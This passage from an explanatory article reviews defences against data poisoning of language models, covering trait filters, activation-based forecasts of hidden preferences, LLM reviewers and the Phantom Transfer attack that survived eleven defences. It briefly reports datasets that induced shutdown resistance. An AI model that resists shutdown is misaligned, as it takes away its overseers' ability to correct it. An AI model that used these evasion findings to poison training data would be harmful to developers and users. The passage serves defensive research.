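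These filters detect only traits for which the developer has a vector, and choosing the right trait isn't always easy. *DataShield* (2026) also found that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant without weakening its recognition of harm, so a filter that screens for data that weakens this recognition could miss the examples that increase compliance.

Scoring examples one at a time may also miss data that is harmful only in combination. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead average the original model's activations over the entire dataset. They add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and use the change in its answers to predict the effect of training. They tested this on datasets that make a model favour something the data never mentions. Neither a keyword search nor a check by GPT-4o found anything in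 these datasets. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but far too small, and the forecast for New York was in the wrong direction. The researchers reported the best result from a range of multiples, which favours the method. Every example in these datasets came from the biased source, and the researchers left mixtures with ordinary data for later work. A poisoner would normally control only part of the data, so the average might hardly move.

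Another way to detect bridging examples is to ask a language model to read the data. Ye and colleagues tested this under conditions closer to a real attack, because their search favoured datasets whose side effects a language model couldn't guess. They then gave the resulting datasets to three other models, which had to choose from a list of eight behaviours. All three missed the intended behaviour in 20% of the datasets. The best model's 86% success rate in their comparison with human researchers is also misleadingly high, because the model named the intended behaviour only 57% of the time. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of those datasets happened to cause.

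Knowing how an attack works may not be enough to defend against it either. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that one form of poisoned data survived eleven defences, including some designed with full knowledge of the attack.

None of these language-model experiments used a dataset of only true statements chosen to mislead. Ye and colleagues' natural-looking datasets come closest, but Kowal and colleagues didn't test persona vectors on anything like them.

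### Sparing the examples that matter

All these defences have trouble with rare and ambiguous examples, because a model learns its boundaries from them. For example, a developer might try to reduce over-refusal by adding a harmless question that sounds alarming, paired with a helpful answer. Its nearest neighbours are harmful requests paired with refusals, so Deep k-NN would drop it. Shortening long gradients also tends to weaken such examples most, because the model gets them wrong and they therefore produce the largest corrections.

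A certificate guaranteeing that nine added training examples can't change an answer applies to honest examples as well as crafted ones. Suppose the models' vote misclassifies a rare bird by a wide enough margin for that guarantee to hold. If the developer added nine correctly labelled photographs of the bird, the vote would still give the same wrong answer.

A developer could instead treat a suspicious example as a reason to collect more data around it. On the number line, one ordinary source-class example in the gap undid most of the attack. If the suspicious example was legitimate, new examples from the gap would support it, and the boundary would stay where it had moved. But this only works if the developer can find more examples in the gap, and gaps often exist because such examples are scarce.
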